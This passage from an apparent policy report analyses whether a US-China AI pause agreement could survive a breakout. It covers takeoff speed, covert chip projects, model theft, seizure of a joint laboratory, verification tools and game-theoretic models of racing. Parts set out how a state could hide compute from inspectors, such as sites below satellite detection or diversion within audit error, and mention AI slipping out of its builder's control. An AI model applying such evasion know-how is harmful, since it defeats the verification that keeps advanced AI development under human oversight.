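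As in Gan's model, a violator could also lose the race and still hold a long temporary lead. Suppose k is 14, the authority needs three months, and the members discover the breach in month 24. The authority restarts in month 27 and finishes in month 30. But the violator has the most capable AI in the world until month 29 and could use it to disable the authority's data centres.

### Stopping at the threshold or passing through it

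A fast takeoff can shorten the period when members are most tempted to break out, but only if the authority keeps advancing its AI. If it halts just below decisive capability, that period continues for as long as the halt lasts, however fast the takeoff was. Plan A's halt would last from 2035 to 2040.

Suppose, for illustration, that each month near the threshold brings a 2% chance that some member attempts a breakout. The chance of at least one attempt is then 70% over a five-year halt and 6% over a three-month passage. The fast passage would have to raise the monthly risk to about 33% to be as dangerous as the halt. It might, because a member that sees only three months left has to act in that time or lose its chance. The monthly risk during a halt is also likely to vary with how well inspections are going and who governs each country.

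The halt also gives members time for safety work, which they would lose by skipping it. In the scenario Gan uses, one developer going through an 18-month takeoff at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. If two countries pause for 36 months at the start and continue their safety research, the combined chance falls to 2.3%, assuming that the first to finish also ends the danger from the other. These numbers come from a scenario, not from measurements, but anyone who proposes an agreement for the sake of safety presumably believes something similar, and would be reluctant to give up the pause just because it tempts members to cheat.

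An authority that carries on is much harder to beat in secret. A covert project that starts from the same point finishes (k − 1)T months after the authority. With k = 14 and a three-month takeoff, that is more than three years. Once the authority has passed the threshold, it may also be able to enforce the agreement itself, for instance by finding hidden data centres that human analysts would miss or by locking a covert project out of its own chips. The members would have to allow this, and any of them might be the next target.

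A member that could not build a decisive system before the authority did would have more reason to capture the authority. Under a halt, whoever seizes the joint laboratory still has to finish a system that is just short of decisive. If the authority is already passing through the threshold, most of that work is done. The other members, with only their own smaller stocks of chips, would then be 14 times slower than whoever holds the laboratory.

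A faster takeoff is worse here because it gives the other members less time to respond. If they need three months to agree on a blockade or a military strike, a government that seizes the authority at the start of an 18-month takeoff has to hold out for 15 months after they act. If the takeoff lasts two weeks, the government has won before they agree. A slow takeoff protects them only if the government moves early. The government could instead wait until halfway through, when about three months of work remain in Gan's model, and face no organised response until it had finished.

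Members who foresaw this might cheat or attack before the authority got that far. Delaney gives about a 60% chance that China would delay American AI development by at least six months, through cyberattacks, sabotage or worse, if it expected to lose nearly all its power otherwise. That estimate is about a race between rivals, but a member that thought another was taking over the joint laboratory would be in much the same position. A slow takeoff gives that member time to find out what is happening and protest, but also time to prepare an attack over a false suspicion.

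### What Gan's model tests

Takeoff speed seems to hardly matter in Gan's results. Doubling the takeoff from 18 to 36 months moves the last workable month of the agreement only from month 18.9 to 19.1, whereas doubling the growth rate of computing power makes it about eight months earlier.

The takeoff length has so little effect because, in both versions, Gan sets the rates of copying and research so that a follower that cheats on the first day needs 12 months to catch up. After two years of compliance, that time has shrunk to 5.74 months in the 18-month case and 5.80 in the 36-month case, so the agreement ends at almost the same date. The check shows that the result doesn't depend on one particular takeoff length as long as the initial catch-up time is 12 months. It doesn't test a faster takeoff, including one that shortens the response window.

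A faster takeoff might not change the catch-up time much. A follower that is six months behind has to make the progress that the leader made in six months. In a faster takeoff, that progress is a larger gain in capability, but research is also more productive along the way. In the version of Gan's model without copying, the catch-up time depends on the follower's lag in months, its research capacity relative to the leader's and how long the pause has lasted, but not on how steeply AI speeds up research.

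Takeoff speed matters once the violator has drawn level and is trying to build a decisive lead. Suppose a breakout is decisive only when the violator has completed the whole takeoff. Under Gan's formula for two equal countries, cooperation can then last until month 22.8 with an 18-month takeoff. Putting other lengths into the formula gives about month 46 for a 36-month takeoff, if the pause lasts that long, and month 5.7 for a nine-month one. With a six-month takeoff, the two countries never sign, because the response window starts below the critical 6.89 months.

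So in the same model, takeoff speed can be almost irrelevant or can be enough to rule out an agreement, depending on what the violator has to achieve. Even these dates may be generous, because Gan assumes that a restart at any time within the window brings back an open race on the original terms. If the two countries are equally matched, one that restarts a month before its rival finishes would be too far behind to catch up.

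A slower takeoff also changes how much the pause achieves. With a 36-month takeoff, a 36-month pause leaves a 10.3% chance of catastrophe instead of 2.3%, and most of that risk comes from the follower, whose safety research is slower. If the agreement requires the follower to match the leader's safety research, the chance falls to 1.5%, and cooperation can last until month 31.7, compared with month 25.5 with the shorter takeoff. At that point, the scheduled restart would come before a breakout could succeed.

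In practice, a faster takeoff could also speed up the growth of computing power, if AI learns to design chips and run the factories that make them. This is especially a risk under Plan A, because it lets people use expert-level AI throughout the halt. Under Gan's assumptions, faster growth in computing power would shorten the agreement even if a faster takeoff alone did not.

### How fast might takeoff be?

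Nobody has seen a takeoff, but there is now evidence of how much AI speeds up AI research at one leading company. A small team from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop that would drive a takeoff.) METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

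The estimate depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check the strongest part of the case.

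*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the pace of AI progress requires a much larger boost to researchers' labour. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) AI improves through both better algorithms and more training compute, so if only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If experiments and labour matter equally, getting that two- to threefold gain from labour alone takes four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find, which pushes Cotra's estimate up to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about 12 times.

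If better AI keeps making researchers faster, progress could compound. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, but a trend that has lasted about a year is a weak basis for predicting the next year. A twofold speed-up is also far below the level at the end of Gan's takeoff, where AI makes research ten times as productive for the same computing power.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will reach various milestones, including the full automation of coding. Gan reports forecasts from a 2026 version of how long it will take to get from that milestone to AI that outperforms top experts in every field. The medians range from 9 to 18 months, but the 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. The forecasters therefore expect this step to take about a year but don't rule out a decade. The whole takeoff would take longer,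 since it continues until AI far exceeds human experts.

METR's findings then led Lifland and colleagues to expect these milestones much sooner. The group estimates that AI is now speeding up progress by 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The group now expects that in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. It gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. If both happened in 2027, less than a year would separate them. The group published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, but thought they were unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

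A takeoff might not need many new chips. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has examined one driven only by better software. Whether progress speeds up depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does the research and r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last, even with a fixed stock of chips. With r = 2, each doubling takes about 29% less time than the one before. If r is below 1, progress slows down unless more chips are added. According to Lifland and colleagues, superintelligence arrives in about a year in a toy model of Davidson's if software alone can sustain the acceleration. In a 2025 paper for Forethought, Davidson and Tom Houlden guessed that such a takeoff had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one,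 and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years.

A software-driven takeoff would make inspection harder, because a covert project could accelerate without buying anything inspectors might notice. But the authority would benefit from the same acceleration and keep its advantage in computing power.

Sceptics such as the researcher Ege Erdil expect a longer wait. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. A late takeoff could still be fast, so these forecasts are only indirect evidence about speed, but they suggest that governments may have more time to negotiate and build up inspections before the temptation to break out becomes serious.

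The agreement would be less fragile if a shortage of experiments slowed the takeoff. Cotra's arithmetic assumes that extra labour can keep making up for this shortage. If it can't, AI researchers will spend their time waiting for chips, and progress will slow towards the rate at which computing power grows. This would slow a covert project more than the authority, because the project would have far fewer chips for experiments. T and k would both be larger, and so would the margin.

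If the faster forecasts are right, the main problem may be that an agreement comes too late. In Plan A, the United States and China make their deal in 2029 and pause six years later. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to replace human AI researchers two years before that deal. Governments that signed during a takeoff would have had little time to count chips or set up inspections, and T might already be a few months when they signed.

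## How could a member break out, and would the others notice in time?

A member could break out by running a covert project on undeclared chips, stealing the authority's models, or seizing the joint laboratory if it is on that member's territory. A covert project using only the chips a state could plausibly hide would probably take more than a decade, so the others would have a long time to find it. Stealing the models could save the violator years. Everyone would notice a seizure within hours, but by then the violator would have the most advanced AI and perhaps most of the chips.

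### A covert project on undeclared chips

A covert project would give a member AI that the others could neither inspect nor switch off. Its main weakness is a shortage of chips, which Plan A is designed to maintain. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them into data centres that both countries could audit. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on *Astral Codex Ten* by a contributor to the scenario, reports the scenario team's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The biggest data centres are hard to hide, and sales records should lead to most of the other chips.

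In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the missing 1.5% would be 3 million. One government would probably not hold them all. Plan A assumes a Chinese covert project with about 500,000. It also estimates that a competent diversion effort could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear proof. Its median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detection.

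In the scenario, about half of the world's chips, or 100 million H100-equivalents, are used for AI research. That is 200 times as many as the covert project has. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, the covert project would take about 14 (√200) times as long as everyone else to do the same research.

This roughly matches the scenario's dates. The restrictions begin about a year before an unrestricted race would have produced superintelligence, yet the covert project reaches it only in about 2044. One reader asked why one year of work should take more than ten. The authors' basic answer to such questions is that the project has far fewer chips.

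The table applies the same arithmetic to other sizes. Its electricity figures scale up an estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW). Newer chips would need less power for the same work.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of world total | Times slower than legal research | Time to do one year's work | Power needed |
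|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 100 | 100 years | 13 MW |
| 100,000 | 0.05% | 32 | 32 years | 130 MW |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 14 | 14 years | 650 MW |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 8 | 8 years | 1,950 MW |
| 3 million | 1.5% | 6 | 6 years | 3,900 MW |

A violator therefore has to choose between speed and secrecy. The largest project in the table would use about as much electricity as four large nuclear reactors produce, and would still need six years.

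These times depend heavily on the assumption that research speed grows with the square root of computing power. If the exponent were 0.3 instead of 0.5, a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would be only 5 times slower, and if it were 0.7, the project would be 41 times slower. A long project would also wear out its chips. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement guessed that most AI chips fail after about five years of use, so a 14-year project might have to replace its chips more than once while inspectors were tracking new ones.

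### How small a site can inspectors find?

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping banned work at monitored sites, keeping new chips from reaching unmonitored sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computing power needed for a violation falls.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one test, software that searches satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four of the smaller ones. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or a hotel. At 100, the site looks like an ordinary commercial building from outside.

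These limits apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. If a state is hiding one, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the larger size difficult to conceal. A single site at the top of that range would have a fifth of the chips that Plan A assumes, but a government might have several such sites.

Sales records would help, but they leave gaps. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten consider, researchers using public information have traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Further work could probably trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million, or 5%, unaccounted for. Plan A expects only 1.5% to remain missing. Governments could demand records that outside researchers cannot see, so tracing 98.5% may be achievable, but nobody has yet done it. Knowing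 who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. A public catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of the chips.

Enforcing MIRI's draft agreement would require a much more thorough search. The draft, by Scher and colleagues, would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, 16 of them would need about five years to complete a training run at MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 operations. A hidden site with 10,000 chips could do it in three days. Inspectors would have little chance of catching such a run in progress, so they would have to find the chips beforehand.

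That search gets easier if the members control chip production. Every new chip then goes to a monitored site, so inspectors only have to find the chips that existed when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten think such control is feasible today because very few companies can make the chips or the machines that produce them.

### What chip smuggling suggests about detection lags

No such agreement exists yet, so nobody can measure how quickly its members would detect a violation. The closest evidence comes from American efforts to keep advanced chips out of China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (plausible range 290,000 to 1.6 million). The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock at the time, and more than the entire covert project in Plan A.

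Public allegations of chip diversion to China covered almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, though some of those chips may never have arrived. To estimate undetected diversion, Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists detect about 25% of diverted computing power, with a range of 10% to 80%. The 25% is an informed guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It also doesn't measure how quickly anyone noticed. In the largest case, American officials stopped shipments to a suspicious buyer long before prosecutors made the allegations public.

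An agreement might do better because China would be helping to enforce it. Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, and reporters could find dozens of dealers there. But those dealers were also easier to find because they had to advertise for customers, which a government supplying its own covert project would not have to do.

The world's stock of chips is also growing quickly. The estimated 660,000 smuggled by the end of 2025 would be only 0.3% of the 200 million that exist in 2029 in Plan A. But if smugglers continued to obtain 3% of the total, they would have 6 million by then.

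### Stealing the authority's models

A covert project that stole the authority's latest model could skip the work that produced it. If the authority has advanced for two years since the agreement began, a project 14 times slower would need 28 years to repeat that work on its own. But theft wouldn't make the project's later research 14 times faster, and the project would still need hidden chips to run the stolen model and improve on it.

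Copying a model leaves the original in place, so the authority might not notice the theft unless it detected unusual outgoing traffic or heard from an informant. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines the security of data centres, hardware suppliers, staff and software, and warns that developers cannot simply add security at the end. A joint laboratory would face a further problem, because some of the people with legitimate access would work for the governments most likely to steal from it.

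Plan A would keep its models in guarded data centres with outside connections so slow that copying a model over the network would take decades. A one-terabyte model, for example, would take 25 years to copy at 10 kilobits per second, compared with about two hours at a gigabit per second. Guards would also search people for storage devices. But researchers can remember the methods behind a model, so the methods are much harder to protect than the model itself.

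### When better algorithms replace chips

Plan A requires companies to publish their research rather than keep those methods secret, so a covert project would get new algorithms without having to develop them. The AI Futures Project therefore wants most progress during the agreement to come from adding chips, which a covert project cannot copy. One reader attributed about 90% of past algorithmic progress to methods that depend on large amounts of computing power. If that is right, a small project could not fully use much of what it learned.

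A violator would gain more from an algorithm it discovered and kept secret. If a new method made its chips ten times as productive, the 200-fold gap would shrink to 20-fold, and the project would be about 4.5 times slower instead of 14. A hundredfold improvement would almost eliminate its disadvantage.

Even an algorithm that everyone knows about could make a breakout possible. The authority would still have 200 times as many chips, but the violator might not need many to build a decisive AI. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant asked what would keep an agreement stable if both governments knew how to build superintelligence on a few chips. Either could do so secretly, and inspectors would be looking for sites too small to recognise from outside.

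This problem is worse under a long halt that also removes most of the world's chips. In Plan A, a covert project with 100,000 chips would have little strategic value because everyone else has so many more. But an AI Futures Project author was unsure what would happen if the world had dismantled its chip industry and the covert project spent the 2030s improving its algorithms. If the algorithms became ten to a hundred times more efficient, as the author imagined, the project's 100,000 chips could do as much as 1 to 10 million could with 2030 methods.

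### Seizing the joint laboratory

A government that seized the joint laboratory would start with the most advanced model and the chips that trained it, so it would not need to catch up. The foreign staff would notice immediately, and monitoring equipment would probably stop transmitting. The other members would find out within a few hours, but they would still have to decide how to respond.

The host's lead would depend on how much of the members' computing power it had captured. If the laboratory held 90% of the chips used for AI research, the host would have nine times as many as the other members combined and could do research three times as fast as they could. If it held only half, the host would have no advantage in chips but would still have the best model. The laboratory's location and the other members' ability to shut it down are therefore crucial.

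The host might also take over quietly, by having loyal staff use some of the laboratory's chips for secret work. If the laboratory had 100 million H100-equivalents, diverting 0.5% of them would provide as much computing power as Plan A's entire covert project. Inspectors could compare the work that staff declare with the total the chips appear to have done, but a 1% margin of error would be enough to hide a project twice that size. The staff also wouldn't need to smuggle any chips, and they would start from the authority's latest model.

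### Which tools exist now?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent layers of verification. Inspectors could rely on security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three layers depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. According to the paper, these three are the closest to ready, but how well they would work is uncertain because much depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

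Suppose each of the six layers had a 20% chance of exposing secret work at a monitored site in time, independently of the others. The three that depend on people would together have a 49% chance, and all six would have a 74% chance. Inspectors could not install sensors or intercept data at a hidden site until they had found it, so the search would depend more on people, satellites and records.

| Tool | What it could reveal | Readiness |
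|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and sales records | Large data centres, and who bought chips | In use |
| Location trackers in shipments | Chips diverted on the way to a buyer | In limited use |
| Informants, interviews and spying | Any breach that enough people know about | Available now or within a year |
| Inspectors with access to chips | Banned work at a declared site | Possible once governments agree |
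| Devices that intercept data, and power sensors | Undeclared work at a declared site | Need development and testing |
| Security features inside chips | What a chip has been doing | Some are common, but reliable verification is unfinished |

OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* reported in August 2025 that American authorities had secretly placed trackers in selected shipments, but only where they already suspected diversion. This is far from tracking every chip in the world.

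Scher and colleagues would begin with inspectors who have constant physical access to the chips, then rely more on tamper-resistant features inside the chips once these are ready. Plan A estimates that monitoring equipment for data centres could be ready in one to two years. According to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, researchers are building components and pilot systems. One aim is to prove that a group of chips is only running existing models, not training new ones.

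Chinese and Western researchers have also started to work together on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on November 24, covers verification through oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure. The researchers say these approaches vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research and testing. If the two governments signed an agreement tomorrow, they would have to rely mostly on inspectors, informants and spies for at least the first year.

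### From evidence to a response

Inspectors will often find something suspicious long before they can prove a breach. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Inspectors visiting ten a week would need up to two and a half years to cover the sites above 10 MW, and up to 58 years to cover all those above 0.1 MW. Electricity records would also lead them to cryptocurrency mines and factories, which can draw the same steady power as a data centre.

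Governments may also prefer not to act on what they find. Accusing another member could expose a spy or end an agreement that is otherwise working. The officials who receive the evidence may also have assured the public that the other side was complying. Plan A recognises this danger, and some of its hypothetical failures happen because people explain away warnings from a working monitoring system.

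A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement described how this could happen with the plan's rules on publishing research. An Indian company finds a way to improve its AI but publishes too little for others to reconstruct it. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle. By the time it raises the matter with India, several competitors have copied the technique. No disaster has occurred, so nobody thinks the breach is worth a diplomatic crisis.

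## Does the danger of the technology reduce the temptation?

The danger reduces the temptation to break out if a government fears losing control of the system it builds in secret. An uncontrolled system would threaten its builder as well as everyone else, so an unanswered breakout (T) might be worth less as AI becomes more capable. With Gan's payoffs, a government no longer gains by cheating on a compliant partner once it thinks its own project has about a one in three chance of ending in catastrophe. But the same fear could stop other members from responding to a breach, and some governments may not share it.

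### Losing control of the prize

Katzke and Futerman aim this objection at people who want the United States to race to superintelligence. Those people already assume that superintelligence could defeat a great power's army. They argue that such a system would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, but they add that the very rapid progress needed for a decisive advantage would, in theory, also make a loss of control most likely.

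They also expect trouble for a state that keeps control of the system. Whoever ran it would gain enormous power at home, which in the United States would probably be incompatible with democratic checks and balances. This prospect makes a breakout less attractive to the country, though it may encourage a leader who wants that power to order one.

The danger may be greatest at the capability levels that bring the prize. In the takeoff scenario that Gan uses, three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the second half of the capability scale. The chance of catastrophe is 29% in the first half and, for a developer that gets through it, 65% in the second. With Gan's payoffs, breaking out and trying to stop halfway would be worth the risk only if the half-finished takeoff already brought more than 90% of the full prize.

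Katzke and Futerman describe an open race, in which each side hurries because the other does. A covert project has less reason to hurry, since its rivals have stopped, and it can read any safety research they publish. But it has to finish before inspectors find it, it has few chips to spare for safety tests, and it cannot ask outsiders to check its work. A rushed covert project could carry a much higher risk than the 20% in Gan's baseline.

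### The break-even risk

This report's own calculation uses Gan's payoffs and varies only p, the chance that a solo project ends in catastrophe. A successful breakout is then worth T = (1 − p) × 5 − 0.8, while mutual compliance (C) stays at 2.5 and an open race (R) at 1.0. T equals C when p is 34%.

| Risk of a solo project | T | Chance of detection needed | Last workable month |
|---|---|---|---|
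| 10% | 3.7 | 44% | 5 |
| 20% (Gan's baseline) | 3.2 | 32% | 19 |
| 25% | 2.95 | 23% | 29 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 12% | 32, where the model stops |
| 34% or more | 2.5 or less | none | no limit from cheating |

Greater risk makes even a government that is still tempted much easier to deter. Raising the risk from 20% to 25% makes the agreement last ten months longer, about the same extension Gan gets from a large cut in the cost of monitoring.

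When the risk is above 34%, the prisoner's dilemma becomes the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, also called an assurance game. The purpose of monitoring then changes from deterring members to reassuring them that others are complying, and they may need a lot of reassurance. At a risk of 35%, a country complies only if it thinks the chance that the other is cheating is below one in twelve, and at 40%, only if it thinks the chance is below one in three.

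A bigger prize raises the break-even risk, but never above 55%, provided that members who comply eventually share the prize. If sole control is worth 8 instead of 4, the risk has to reach 43% before cheating stops being worthwhile, and if it is worth 20, the risk has to reach 50%. So if the danger of a solo project grew past 55% as AI neared decisive capability, no prize would be large enough to justify a breakout.

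### Models of racing and pausing

The idea of trading safety for speed goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, competing teams decide how many precautions to skip in order to finish first. Hostility between teams and knowledge of each other's progress can each make a disaster more likely. But the model assumes a disaster is no worse than total defeat by a rival, so a sufficiently hostile team has little reason to be careful. Later models drop this assumption.

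*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. Accelerating raises a country's chance of being first, but both countries suffer a shared harm if either accelerates. Suppose being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and accelerating against a cautious rival raises the chance of being first from 50% to 75%. The gain from accelerating is then 0.25 × 8, or 2. If the shared harm is below 2, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 2, mutual caution and a race are both stable.

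In a second version, the countries choose again each round until one of them develops AGI. Let a be the chance that AGI arrives in a given round, N the gain from accelerating minus the shared cost, and I the extra benefit per round of staying cautious. Caution is stable if

a × N < (1 − a) × I.

If N is 1 and I is 0.1, caution is stable only while the chance of AGI is below 9% per round. This is the familiar argument that the temptation to accelerate rises as decisive capability gets closer. But if the technology is dangerous enough to make N negative, the temptation falls as that capability gets closer. Suppose N is −1 and accelerating brings an extra 0.1 per round in ordinary benefits, so that I is −0.1. The countries then have a reason to accelerate while AGI is far away, but caution becomes stable once the chance of AGI exceeds 9% per round.

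Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a catastrophe has to be before states pause. A state that races has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses takes no such risk and might still win, but a racer beats an equally capable rival that pauses 82% of the time in their main case. A safe win is worth 1. A state does best to pause alongside a rival that is also pausing if the cost of a catastrophe is above

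(W/r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × L − 1,

where W is the winner's advantage (1 means winner takes all), r is the risk from racing, σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and L is the state's chance of losing if both sides make the same choice. The table applies this formula and its counterpart for a rival that races, with W = 1, r = 0.15 and σ = 0.1.

| Chance of winning if both choose alike | Cost above which it pauses if the rival pauses | Cost above which it pauses even if the rival races |
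|---|---|---|
| 90% | pauses at any cost | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 10% | 3.7 | 16.8 |

With these settings, a rival's victory without a catastrophe is worth 0. A threshold of 1.6 therefore means that a catastrophe is 1.6 times as far below that outcome as one's own victory is above it. A government that expects a catastrophe to cause human extinction would easily meet this threshold, but it may not if it regards defeat by its rival as nearly as bad as extinction.

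When rivals are unequal, the leader may pause while the follower races to take advantage of the pause, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". This happens if the leader has a 90% chance of winning and the harm from a catastrophe is between 1.0 and 3.7, because the leader then pauses whatever the follower does. It suggests that a weaker member could be more willing than the leader to gamble on a dangerous project.

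The same formula also shows how temptation could rise as AI nears decisive capability, since the winner's advantage presumably grows and the uncertainty, σ, shrinks. With an advantage of 0.7 and σ of 0.2, equally matched rivals pause together if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds 0.2. With an advantage of 1 and σ of 0.1, the harm must exceed 1.6, so the rivals must fear catastrophe more to keep pausing.

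The two models differ on what a country should do once its rival is racing. In RAND's model, the shared harm is already certain at that point, so holding back achieves nothing. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, holding back makes it slightly more likely that a careful project finishes first, so a country that is frightened enough pauses even while its rival races. That willingness to pause would weaken an agreement that relies on the threat of a race.

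### A race too deadly to restart

If the other members carry out their threat to restart, the world has two dangerous projects instead of one. With Gan's baseline payoffs, the threat is believable only while the risk of an open race is below 53%. Above 53%, a country that discovers a breach does better by waiting and hoping that the violator keeps control. The violator can work this out in advance, so the risk of being caught by inspectors doesn't deter it.

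This happens when Gan replaces the assumed risks with those from the takeoff scenario, in which a race begun at the start of the pause has an 80% chance of catastrophe and a completed pause has a 2.3% chance. At first, no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. At the baseline cost of monitoring, cooperation is then workable only until month 10.4. The members would have to get through the first six months without a credible punishment.

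Less danger doesn't solve the problem. In Gan's milder scenario, a race has a 28% chance of catastrophe, so the threat to restart it is believable from the first day. But avoiding the race is also worth less, so the members stop being willing to pay for enough monitoring at month 0.1, or at month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

The next table, also calculated for this report, multiplies all three of Gan's baseline risks (10% if both comply, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race) by the same factor. S is the payoff from waiting while the other side advances.

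| Risks compared with the baseline | C | T | R | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.65 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 0.7 | Members won't pay for enough monitoring |
| Same | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Workable until month 19 |
| One and a half times | 2.35 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Cheating pays, and nobody restarts |
| Double | 2.2 | 2.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | Cheating no longer pays |

In the third row, the technology is dangerous enough to deter the victim from responding with its own project, but not enough to deter the violator. With these payoffs, this happens when the risks are between 1.4 and 2 times the baseline. Threatening to sabotage the covert project would avoid the problem, because sabotage removes a dangerous project instead of adding a second one, but it could start a war.

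### Safer technology, stronger temptation

Most people who want an agreement hope to use the time for safety research. If the research succeeds, it also makes a breakout safer for the violator. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research cuts the remaining hazard by 64%. A member that has stopped halfway up the capability scale would face a 65% chance of catastrophe if it went on alone at full speed. After one year of research that chance falls to about 31%, and after two years to about 12%. Even if compliance became perfectly safe, a member would still be better off cheating whenever doing so carried less than a 28% risk of catastrophe.

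Gan finds that matched safety research would prolong the agreement, but this assumes that a violator would return to its own, less safe methods, and its engineers are unlikely to forget what they have learned. If that knowledge made a breakout safer by the same proportion as compliance and left the risk of a race unchanged, the agreement would end around month 15, compared with 19 months without any matched research. Roussel and colleagues similarly expect that, in a version of their model that unfolds over time, states would pause only until further safety gains were worth less than getting ahead of their rival.

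### What do governments believe?

How tempted leaders are to cheat depends on the risk they perceive. Suppose two governments trust their own engineers, and each estimates the risk at 20% for its own covert project and 40% for its rival's. With Gan's payoffs, each would expect to gain by cheating but think that its rival would not. Both might then see little need for inspections, even though both are tempted to cheat.

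A breakout also requires only one optimistic leader. If an agreement involves ten leaders over its lifetime, and each independently has a 10% chance of thinking a solo project is safe enough to be worthwhile, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will think so.

No leader has published an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders on November 19 that AI is "almost completely good, but it's got some bad elements", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). That remark is hard to reconcile with a belief that the chance is one in three.

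President Xi Jinping talks about control more directly. People's Daily's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026) reports that Xi asked an AI conference in July how humans can get along with thinking machines. At their November meeting, Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). But Xi also sees much to gain from AI. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him calling the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth".

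Britain put catastrophic risk on the diplomatic agenda when it hosted the first AI safety summit in November 2023. Roussel and colleagues cite the declaration that 28 countries signed there as a sign that governments increasingly fear a loss of control. The United States and China both signed it, yet no limits have followed. Much of the paper's other support comes from open letters and opinion polls, which are weak evidence of what a head of government would do with a secret lead.

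Speeches are weak evidence, because a government that planned to cheat would have good reason to sound worried about AI. Actions that require a sacrifice are stronger evidence. Washington's November restrictions on China's access to chips in overseas data centres may reduce American companies' sales, which suggests that it still thinks the lead in AI is worth losing some sales for.

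## What do nuclear and biological arms agreements show about breakout?

Fear of losing control may not stop every government from cheating, so the record of nuclear and biological arms agreements matters. Inspectors have sometimes given governments months or years of warning, but governments have often used that time badly. Agreements have also failed at the outset or through open withdrawal, as well as through a secret dash near the end. These cases don't fully test the argument about AI, because no violator was close to lasting dominance.

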